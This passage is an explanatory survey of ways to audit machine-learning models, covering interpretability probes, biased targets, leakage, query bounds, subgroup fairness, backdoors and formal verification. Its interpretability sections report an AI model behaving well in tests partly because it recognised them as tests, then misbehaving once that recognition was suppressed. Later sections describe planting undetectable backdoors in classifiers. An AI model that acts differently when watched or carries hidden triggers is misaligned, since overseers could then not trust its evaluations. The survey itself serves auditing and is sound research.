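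An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts like those in the training set but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have had less chance to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

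The team also fitted linear probes to the rebuilt activations, ĥ. These probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes fitted to the original activations, h, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information about harm. An auditor who looked only at the autoencoder's features would miss that information.

Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, but did not call them useless. They had used the autoencoders' features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and that a probe could have learned to detect the formatting instead of harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot such accidental patterns about as well.

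Nobody knows which concepts a real language model contains, so nobody can check a list of its features against the right answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial data from features they had chosen. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, but the result makes it risky to treat a list of features as an inventory of what a model represents.

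### Whether anyone can understand a whole network

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a large network to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller one. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

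They also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those units explained the model's performance less well. An earlier method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly most affected a network's output. A 2020 study found that the highlighted areas barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers.

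This criticism applies most strongly to the hope of ruling out failures by understanding a whole model, because that would require an account with no important gaps. It has little effect on the case for giving auditors internal access. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many units, something nobody can do through queries alone. The DeepMind probe that detected harmful requests also needed activations.

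Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers who reported the disappointing results, moved towards a similar position. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. He wanted a portfolio of methods that would each add some confidence that a system is safe. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out the DeepMind team's new approach, advises researchers to choose a concrete task and try the simplest methods first.

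*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case at Anthropic where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need to understand the rest of the network to do this. An auditor limited to queries could have tried to make the tests more realistic, but could not have reduced the recognition directly.

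### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that reads part of a model's working directly as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which in this case shows how a small change in each activation at one layer would alter each activation at the last layer. The effect differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions in the text:

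J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

They multiply the activations at the chosen layer by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

These words often appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". When the model read made-up search results, the words included "fake" and "injection", although its reply did not necessarily mention suspicion. The researchers also applied the lens to a model they had trained to write malicious code and found "secretly" and "trick".

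Interventions showed that the model uses some of this information. While the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. An auditor who tried only one of these tasks would have misjudged how much that direction mattered. In a broader test, according to Anthropic, blocking all such representations left Claude able to hold a normal conversation but unable to do more demanding thinking.

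The lens covers only part of what a model computes. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. In a commentary invited by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that the representations it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. If "trick" does not appear, the model may still represent the idea in the remaining variation, or in a form that takes several words to express.

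Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with published weights. Tests with several languages and with spelling mistakes gave similar results, but tests with poetry and arithmetic did not, which may be because the team made mistakes or the model was too weak. The method works almost as well with 10 prompts as with 1,000, so anyone with a model's weights can try it, but an outsider who can only send queries to Claude cannot.

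Nanda expects the lens to help auditors more by suggesting explanations than by confirming them. The words "fake" and "injection" pointed him to an explanation he would not have thought of, but he expects many false alarms. He is also cautious about one of Anthropic's results. When the researchers removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional" during a test, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. It may have behaved well earlier because it recognised the test. But removing "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and not writing down its suspicion may be enough to change its behaviour. Nanda does not expect the lens to flag everything important in a model, and he says that almost no existing interpretability method can.

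## The case for checking the data, the target and the intended use

Understanding every weight in a model would show only how it turns inputs into outputs. A fault can also lie in how a hospital recorded its cases, in the target the developers chose, or in how people use the predictions. Some researchers think auditors should look for these faults first, because neither the weights nor the outputs reveal them.

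### Readmissions that nobody recorded

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and 200 from each group are back in a hospital within 30 days. The northern patients all return to the same hospital. Half of the southern patients who return go to another one nearer home, and the first hospital never hears about it. Its records therefore contain 200 readmissions from the north and 100 from the south. A model fitted to them learns

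log-odds = −1.39 − 0.81S

where S is 1 for a southern patient and 0 for a northern one. It predicts 20% for northern patients and 10% for southern ones, although the true rate is 20% for both. If the hospital gives extra care to everyone above 15%, all the northern patients get it and none of the southern ones do.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem. The hospital recorded their returns in the same way, so 20% of the northern patients and 10% of the southern ones would appear to have come back. These rates match the model's predictions, so the model is perfectly calibrated against the records.

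Reading the formula doesn't show whether the model is right either. In another city, southern patients might really be healthier and return only 10% of the time. If the hospital there recorded every return, its developers would have the same table of past cases and would fit the same formula. The two models would have identical weights, outputs and test results, but only one would be right, and neither querying nor inspecting them could show which.

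An auditor needs evidence from outside the hospital's own records. She might learn from the documentation that "readmission" means a return to the same hospital, as it did for the children's hospital models. To measure the gap, she could use an insurer's claims, which cover every hospital, or phone some patients. Of the 900 southern patients with no recorded return, 100 did return. If she called 50 of the 900 at random and all of them answered truthfully, she would have about a 0.2% chance of finding no missing return. Patients who are back in hospital may be harder to reach, so the calls could still understate the gap.

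### What documents add to an audit

Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a bias in a dataset, as it does in this example. They also argue that outside-the-box access makes audits more efficient. To retrain a large model, an auditor needs settings that its developers may have spent weeks or months finding, and having their code saves her that time. If she can read the results of their internal tests, she can concentrate on what those tests did not cover.

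Documents also help an auditor decide where to look for faults. If they show that a chatbot's training examples came from one narrow group of people, she knows which social biases to test for. When a developer claims to have repaired a fault, she can compare the weights from before and after the repair and see which examples the developer used. Casper and colleagues expect that developers who must document their decisions will take fewer risks, because an auditor could trace a fault back to one of those decisions.

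How much an auditor gains depends on the documents. A model card, a short summary of a model, is less informative than full records of training and testing. As far as Casper and colleagues knew in early 2024, the outside audits AI companies had arranged involved queries and limited documents such as model cards.

### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra attention from nurses and doctors. The industry estimates that these models score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used models, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs and scores, knew its target, and could link each patient to later insurance claims, diagnoses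 and laboratory results, so none of their calculations required the model's weights.

The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

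The developers had left race out of the inputs. The disparity came from the target, which was the patient's medical costs in the following year. The model looked fair when its scores were compared with those costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference in cost, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes.

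To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target, and compared the patients each model scored in its top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
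| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had much less effect on how well the models found expensive or ill patients. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, which shows the size of the original disparity. None of the new models came close to a 46.5% share.

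The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected little of the bias themselves. They could decide whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients in each band with the worst predicted health.

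People who judge models by their results can point out that comparing scores with outcomes exposed this fault, but the researchers had to use an outcome other than the one the model predicted. The target was no secret, since a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used models had measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Even with complete documentation, an auditor would have had to measure patients' health to learn how badly cost represented it.

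The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because it leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. And the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones the programme would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit is a question about cause and effect, which hospitals avoid by assuming that patients with greater needs would benefit more.

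### Whether a better target is enough

Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of bias fixable. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, are more pessimistic. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. The term covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because that model predicts no future event.

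Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. For each of the eight, they compared what the users wanted to know with what the model predicted. They identify Impact Pro, listed in the table below, as the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

| System | What users want to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
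| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care placement or several referrals within two years |
| Impact Pro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as at high risk |

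Several of these targets are partly decisions by institutions. Officials decide which children go into foster care, so a model that predicts placements well may be predicting what officials do, and can miss abuse that nobody reported. Social scientists call a measurement valid if it captures what it is supposed to. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this idea to prediction models and turns it into questions for people deciding whether to build one.

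Even a valid target may not lead to a good decision. A university that correctly predicts that a student will drop out still doesn't know whether money, tutoring or anything else would keep her there. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy choices need only a prediction. For example, someone who expects rain should take an umbrella, and taking it has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues found no choices of this kind among the cases they analysed.

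To show how faults combine, they imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Because accidents are rare, the developers use speeding violations as a stand-in. The training data include nobody under 16. Neighbourhood is a strong predictor, so families move to wealthier areas to get their children a licence. An auditor could test this model thoroughly on past drivers without learning how 15-year-olds drive or foreseeing that families would move.

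Wang and colleagues list seven such flaws and find at least partial evidence of each in all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the abstract of their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", and in the 2024 journal version they write instead that it fails on its own terms.

Their opponents ask what would replace these models. Wang and colleagues cite Johnson and Zhang, who argue that ordinary bureaucratic rules have vague aims and crude categories, and that officials rarely test whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test them, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. But a county that drops its screening model must still choose which families to investigate, and a social worker may rely on the same incomplete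 reports. To show that the county should abandon the model, someone has to compare the model's mistakes with those of the alternative. The 84% reduction at Impact Pro's manufacturer suggests that a redesign can sometimes remove much of a flaw, provided someone has the data to find it.

### Test scores that are too good

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it won't have in real use. Suppose the readmission table has a column for how many follow-up calls nurses made in the 30 days after discharge, and nurses stop calling patients who are back in hospital. The model learns that few calls mean a readmission. The test set has the same column, so the model appears very accurate. But the hospital needs the prediction on the day of discharge, before nurses have made any calls.

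In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered evidence of leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. They also re-examined studies that had claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test cases together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no longer substantially better. An auditor can look for leakage by checking when each value was entered and how the developers separated the test cases.

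A clean test can still leave the choice of model open. Suppose everyone in the readmission records who lives alone has also had a prior admission. The original formula and a simpler one,

log-odds = −2 + 0.8A + 1.5B

then agree on every patient in both the training set and the test set. For a patient who lives alone and has no prior admission, however, the original predicts 19.8% and the simpler formula 37.8%. Nothing in the hospital's data favours either.

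D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks performed almost equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. An auditor who knows of such a gap can query the model on the missing kind of case, but she needs new outcomes for those cases to tell whether its answers are right.

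### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Some outcomes are missing because of a decision. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, it knows the default rate among its borrowers is 5%, but not how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If it had approved everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 43%. A model trained on the 600 has never been tested on the people the lender is most inclined to refuse.

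*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court can see whether a defendant offends before trial only if the judge releases him. Judges may also notice things the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, so the people they release may be safer than detained people with identical records.

Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges receive similar groups of 100 defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. Researchers can start with the 90, whose outcomes are known, and use the model to choose ten more to detain. They then compare offending among the remaining 80 with offending among the 80 the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases roughly at random. The method also can't evaluate a model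 that would release people whom even the lenient judge detained. A lender can get the missing outcomes more directly by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

### Predictions that meet a different population

Distribution shift can make a model's probabilities badly wrong even when its training records are good. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. The tool's risk thresholds are badly miscalibrated there, so courts detain too many people.

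Suppose 10% of people in the training data reoffend, but only 1% do in a new county, and that reoffenders and other defendants otherwise look the same in both places. The odds of reoffending are 1 to 9 in the training data and 1 to 99 in the county, so correcting a prediction means dividing its odds by 11. A defendant with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of 8.3%. The AUROC would not reflect this error, since the ranking stays the same. The county would need outcomes for its own defendants to detect it.

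Using a model can itself cause a shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Imagine a group of patients who would return 60% of the time without extra care. Nurses give more care when the predicted risk p is higher, and the actual rate becomes

actual rate = 0.6 − 0.4p

If the model predicts 60%, only 36% of the patients return. The hospital retrains it on the new records and it predicts 36%, so the nurses do less and 45.6% return. After further rounds, the prediction settles at 42.9%, which matches the share of patients who return. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data that result from its use no longer changes it.

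They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the average error curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the error can change. If the hospital model minimises squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.4, so the predictions settle as the model is retrained. If the actual rate were 0.6 − p, ε would be 1, and the predictions would keep alternating between 60% and zero with each retraining.

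A stable model can still mislead its users. An auditor who compares the predicted 42.9% with the records will find perfect calibration. But if an administrator uses this figure to decide that these patients need less care than patients at 50%, more of them will return, as in the case of asthma and pneumonia. Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a higher bail amount, which a court may set because of a high risk score, can make reoffending more likely.

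### Which assumptions an auditor can check

Each assumption calls for different evidence. In the table below, "records" means documents and data about how the developers made the model.

| Assumption | What can check it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only the recorded race does not change the output | Queries | Other inputs may stand in for race |
| The probabilities are right at a new hospital | New outcome data | Patients and treatment may change again |
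| The hospital's records include every readmission | New outcome data | The data must come from outside the hospital |
| The target tracks what users care about | New outcome data | Someone has to measure that quantity separately |
| Refused applicants would have defaulted as often as predicted | New outcome data | The lender has to approve some of them |
| Every input was available at the time of the prediction | Records only | A drop in accuracy in use is a warning, but doesn't identify the cause |
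| The test cases were not in the training data | Records only | Queries give hints, as when a language model completes a test question word for word |
| The developers did not choose the model by its test results | Records only | They may not have kept a full log |
| One particular patient would have returned without extra care | Not at all | A trial gives only averages for groups |
| The model will stay accurate after the next change in medical practice | Not at all in advance | Monitoring can reveal a failure afterwards |

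Whether a hospital should aim to cut costs or to treat the sickest patients is a different matter, which no data can decide.

### Documentation and who verifies it

Researchers have designed standard documents for many of the items that require records. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first released in 2018, asks the creators of a dataset why they collected it, how they obtained the labels, what they removed and which uses would be unsuitable. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, give a model's intended uses, describe its test data and break down its performance by group. For clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI in 2024, a 27-item checklist for research papers. It requires authors to report where their data came from, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing values.

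A good TRIPOD+AI report on the two-neighbourhood model would state that the outcome was a return to the same hospital. A reader could then ask about readmissions to other hospitals. But neither the report nor a datasheet could give the number of missing readmissions, because the authors wouldn't know it. Authors can also satisfy the checklist by fully describing a poor method.

In all three cases, the people who made the data or the model usually write the document. Journal editors and reviewers can compare a TRIPOD+AI checklist with the manuscript, but they seldom see the patient records. A company may publish a model card that nobody outside the company has checked.

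*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their large general-purpose models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Most published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how far leakage has inflated the test scores.

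The average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about its data. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, scored an average of 30 for transparency. Anyone can examine the activations of such a model and still not know what data it was trained on. The type of customer seems to matter more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points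 as the rest for information on data and other inputs.

The index measures disclosure. Seven of the 13 companies supplied their own reports, and researchers collected the information on the other six with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. A company earns a point by disclosing enough information on a subject, which is weaker evidence than an outsider's inspection of the training data.

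A legal duty to disclose could discourage false statements. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* describes a bill in the US House of Representatives that would have the Federal Trade Commission require summaries of training data, known limitations and intended uses. The commission could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The bill would exempt "fully open-source" models, so its effect on companies that release weights but not data would depend on how the commission interprets that phrase. To catch a company that misdescribed its training data, the commission would also need a way to compare the summary with the data.

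## What a finite number of queries can prove

Supporters of the five positions disagree about how much an auditor can prove by querying a model. Part of that disagreement can be settled mathematically, assuming the owner always returns the model's real output and doesn't switch models during the audit. A few queries can then fully reveal a simple model, but an auditor can send millions to a complicated one and still miss a serious fault.

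### Recovering a model from its answers

The readmission model has four coefficients, and an auditor can find them with four queries. She enters each kind of patient and converts the returned probability to log-odds. The patient with neither risk factor has log-odds of −2, which is the starting value. A prior admission alone gives −1.2, so its weight is 0.8. Living alone gives −1.4, so its weight is 0.6. For the patient with both, the starting value and the two weights add up to −0.6, but the model returns 0.3, so the interaction coefficient is 0.9. Percentages rounded to one decimal place are precise enough to recover all four coefficients to within 0.01.

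The four queries also prove that she has found the whole model, because there is no fifth kind of patient. If a model had 46 yes-or-no inputs, she would have to enter about 70 trillion kinds. She can avoid this by assuming something about the model's form. In a logistic regression without interactions, every answer gives her a linear equation

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

in which she knows the log-odds and the inputs x, but not the d weights or the starting value b. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient to solve for these unknowns, provided that no query's equation follows from the others. For 46 inputs, that means 47 queries. If she also allows for an interaction between every pair of inputs, she needs 1,082.

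Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public data sets to stand in for commercial models. They recovered each one with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's prediction service. They also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights. Its equations are not linear, so they had to fit the copy to the answers gradually, as a developer trains a model. After 2,225 queries, the copy gave the same label as the original in 98.7% of test cases, and after 11,125 queries it did so in 99.96%. This agreement doesn't prove what the original does in cases nobody compared.

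These methods need detailed outputs. When a service returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some models. The auditor also has to be able to choose the inputs, which the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS could not do.

An auditor can test her assumption about a model's form, though usually she can't confirm it. If she had assumed that the readmission model has no interaction, three queries would have seemed enough, and a fourth would have shown her she was wrong. With 46 inputs, there are 15,180 possible sets of three, so an interaction among the inputs in one set could go undetected through many checks.

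### What a random sample shows

An auditor who can't recover a model can still measure how often it fails, as long as she can recognise a failure. She draws n cases at random and checks each answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that she sees no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 0.1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 randomly chosen cases all right. If all 3,000 answers are right, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n cases without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so she would need about 3 million such cases to show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million.

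Most models fail more often than that, and then she has to estimate the rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that her estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

Estimating a model's failure rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 cases. Getting within 1 point takes four times as many. Estimating the difference between two groups' failure rates to within 2 points takes about 9,200 cases from each group.

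None of these numbers depends on the size of the model. The same 4,600 cases are enough for the readmission formula or a language model with billions of weights, which supports judging models by their results. In an experiment with 1,650 small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The number of queries and the size of the estimating network mattered more than access to the classifier's internals.

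Both bounds hold only for the distribution from which the auditor drew her cases. Suppose a model fails for every patient with a certain blood disorder, which affects 1 in 10,000 patients at the hospital she studied. If she draws 3,000 patients at random, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the disorder. At a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 100 has it, the model will fail in at least 1% of cases, ten times the limit she reported. The bounds are even less useful against someone trying to make a language model misbehave, because he keeps trying prompts until one works and then reuses it, rather than drawing prompts at random.

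### Faults that random queries miss

Some faults appear only when several inputs take particular values together. Suppose a model has many yes-or-no inputs and gives a wrong answer only when a specific 20 of them match a certain pattern. A query with randomly chosen inputs matches the pattern with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. An auditor who sends 1,000 such queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding the fault, and she would need about 3.1 million for a 95% chance. If the pattern involved 40 inputs, she would need about 3.3 trillion for the same chance.

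A cleverer search helps only if the outputs contain some hint of the pattern. If the output shifts a little whenever another input matches, the auditor can change one input at a time, keep the changes that move the output in the right direction, and reach the fault in about as many queries as the model has inputs. But if the output stays the same until all 20 inputs match, each unsuccessful query rules out only one of the million combinations.

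A fault that affects one real case in a million may hardly matter, but a combination that is rare among random inputs can be common among real patients. The 20 values might describe an elderly person with diabetes and high blood pressure. If such patients make up 1% of the total, 300 randomly chosen records have a 95% chance of including at least one. An auditor is therefore more likely to find such a fault by testing real records than by testing random combinations. Neither method gives much protection against someone who knows the pattern and enters it deliberately.

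### Auditing many subgroups

A model can also treat a group badly without any of the usual comparisons revealing it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. An auditor who checked race and gender separately would find no disparity, although the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

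She could check combinations, but 25 yes-or-no inputs define 50 groups with one condition, 1,200 with two and 18,400 with three, for a total of 19,650. If she tested each group at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair model would produce about 980 false alarms. She can prevent this by requiring more certainty about each group. To be 95% confident that all 19,650 estimates are within 2 points, she needs about 17,000 cases from each group instead of 4,600.

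Many groups are too small to supply that many cases. Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the gap between a group and the whole population by the group's share of that population. A gap of 20 points for 5% of people then counts as much as a gap of 10 points for 10%, and very small groups hardly count. The auditor also has to say in advance which kinds of group she will consider. Otherwise, she could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

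A large data set can meet these requirements, so Kearns and colleagues see computing time as the real obstacle. Without the limit of three conditions, 25 inputs define about 850 billion groups and 50 inputs about 7 × 10²³, too many to check one at a time. The researchers asked whether a faster method could find a badly treated group.

Checking whether a model treats any subgroup differently is provably equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, that of finding a simple rule that predicts labels better than chance, even though there may be no rule that fits them perfectly. The problems are connected because if a model treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict the model's decisions. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve the learning problem for every data set in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's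 size, even when the rules are only combinations of yes-or-no conditions. The same limit therefore applies to auditing all the subgroups defined by such combinations.

The theorem is about the worst case, but ordinary methods often work on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for badly treated groups in a data set on crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. The searches helped them train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups. Such searches are worth running because *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that common methods for making models fair often succeed for single attributes but fail for combinations. Anyone can confirm by counting that a group the search finds is badly treated, but such a group may still exist if the search finds none.

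### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A deliberately hidden fault can be much harder to find than an accidental one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train its loan model. Even if the bank is honest and lets auditors query the model as much as they like, the company may have planted a backdoor that allows it to turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application.

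"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and that no efficient auditor who only sends queries can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption banks and websites already rely on to confirm who sent a message. The altered model is about as accurate as the original, so a test on held-out cases would not expose it. Even people who have seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't produce new ones.

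Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two particular training methods, an auditor can have the training data and the complete model, including its weights, and still be unable to tell a backdoored model from a clean one in any reasonable time. One method, random Fourier features, fits a linear model to randomly chosen waves computed from the inputs. The proof for this method assumes that computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other method produces a network with a single hidden layer of random ReLUs, the same units used in the small readmission networks, which output zero in place of a negative sum. Its proof assumes that a certain kind of faint pattern in noisy data is hard to detect.

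Both kinds of model are far simpler than a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result about weights extends to other training methods. The theorems also don't show that any company has planted such a backdoor, or that accidental faults are equally hard to find.

An owner could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. A little retraining may not be enough, because a trainer can build a backdoor that queries can't detect and that survives such retraining. Adding random noise to every input can work if the owner knows how much an input must change to trigger the backdoor. If the change must be large, the necessary noise may also ruin the model's ordinary predictions.

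### Proving properties from the weights

An auditor who has the weights can try to prove that a fault is absent instead of searching for it. Formal verification covers every input in a region at once. One of the small readmission networks, which has a single ReLU, shows how:

log-odds = −2 + 0.8A + 0.6B + 0.9 × max(0, A + B − 1)

Suppose A and B could take any value between 0 and 1, so that no finite number of queries would cover them all. The auditor can still prove with two short calculations that the predicted risk never exceeds 60%. If A + B is at most 1, the ReLU outputs zero and the log-odds are −2 + 0.8A + 0.6B, which is at most −1.2. If A + B is greater than 1, the log-odds are −2.9 + 1.7A + 1.5B, which is at most 0.3. The predicted risk is therefore at most about 57.4%.

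Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n ReLUs may have 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method settles the question quickly for every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Full access to the weights therefore doesn't guarantee an answer in a practical amount of time.

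Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their program, Reluplex, could often ignore many of the ReLUs. They used it on 45 prototype networks for helping unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network never outputs that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

The problem doesn't arise for additive models without pair terms. Their highest possible log-odds is the starting value plus the highest point of each curve, so one sum is enough even for a model with hundreds of inputs.

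### What verifiers can handle

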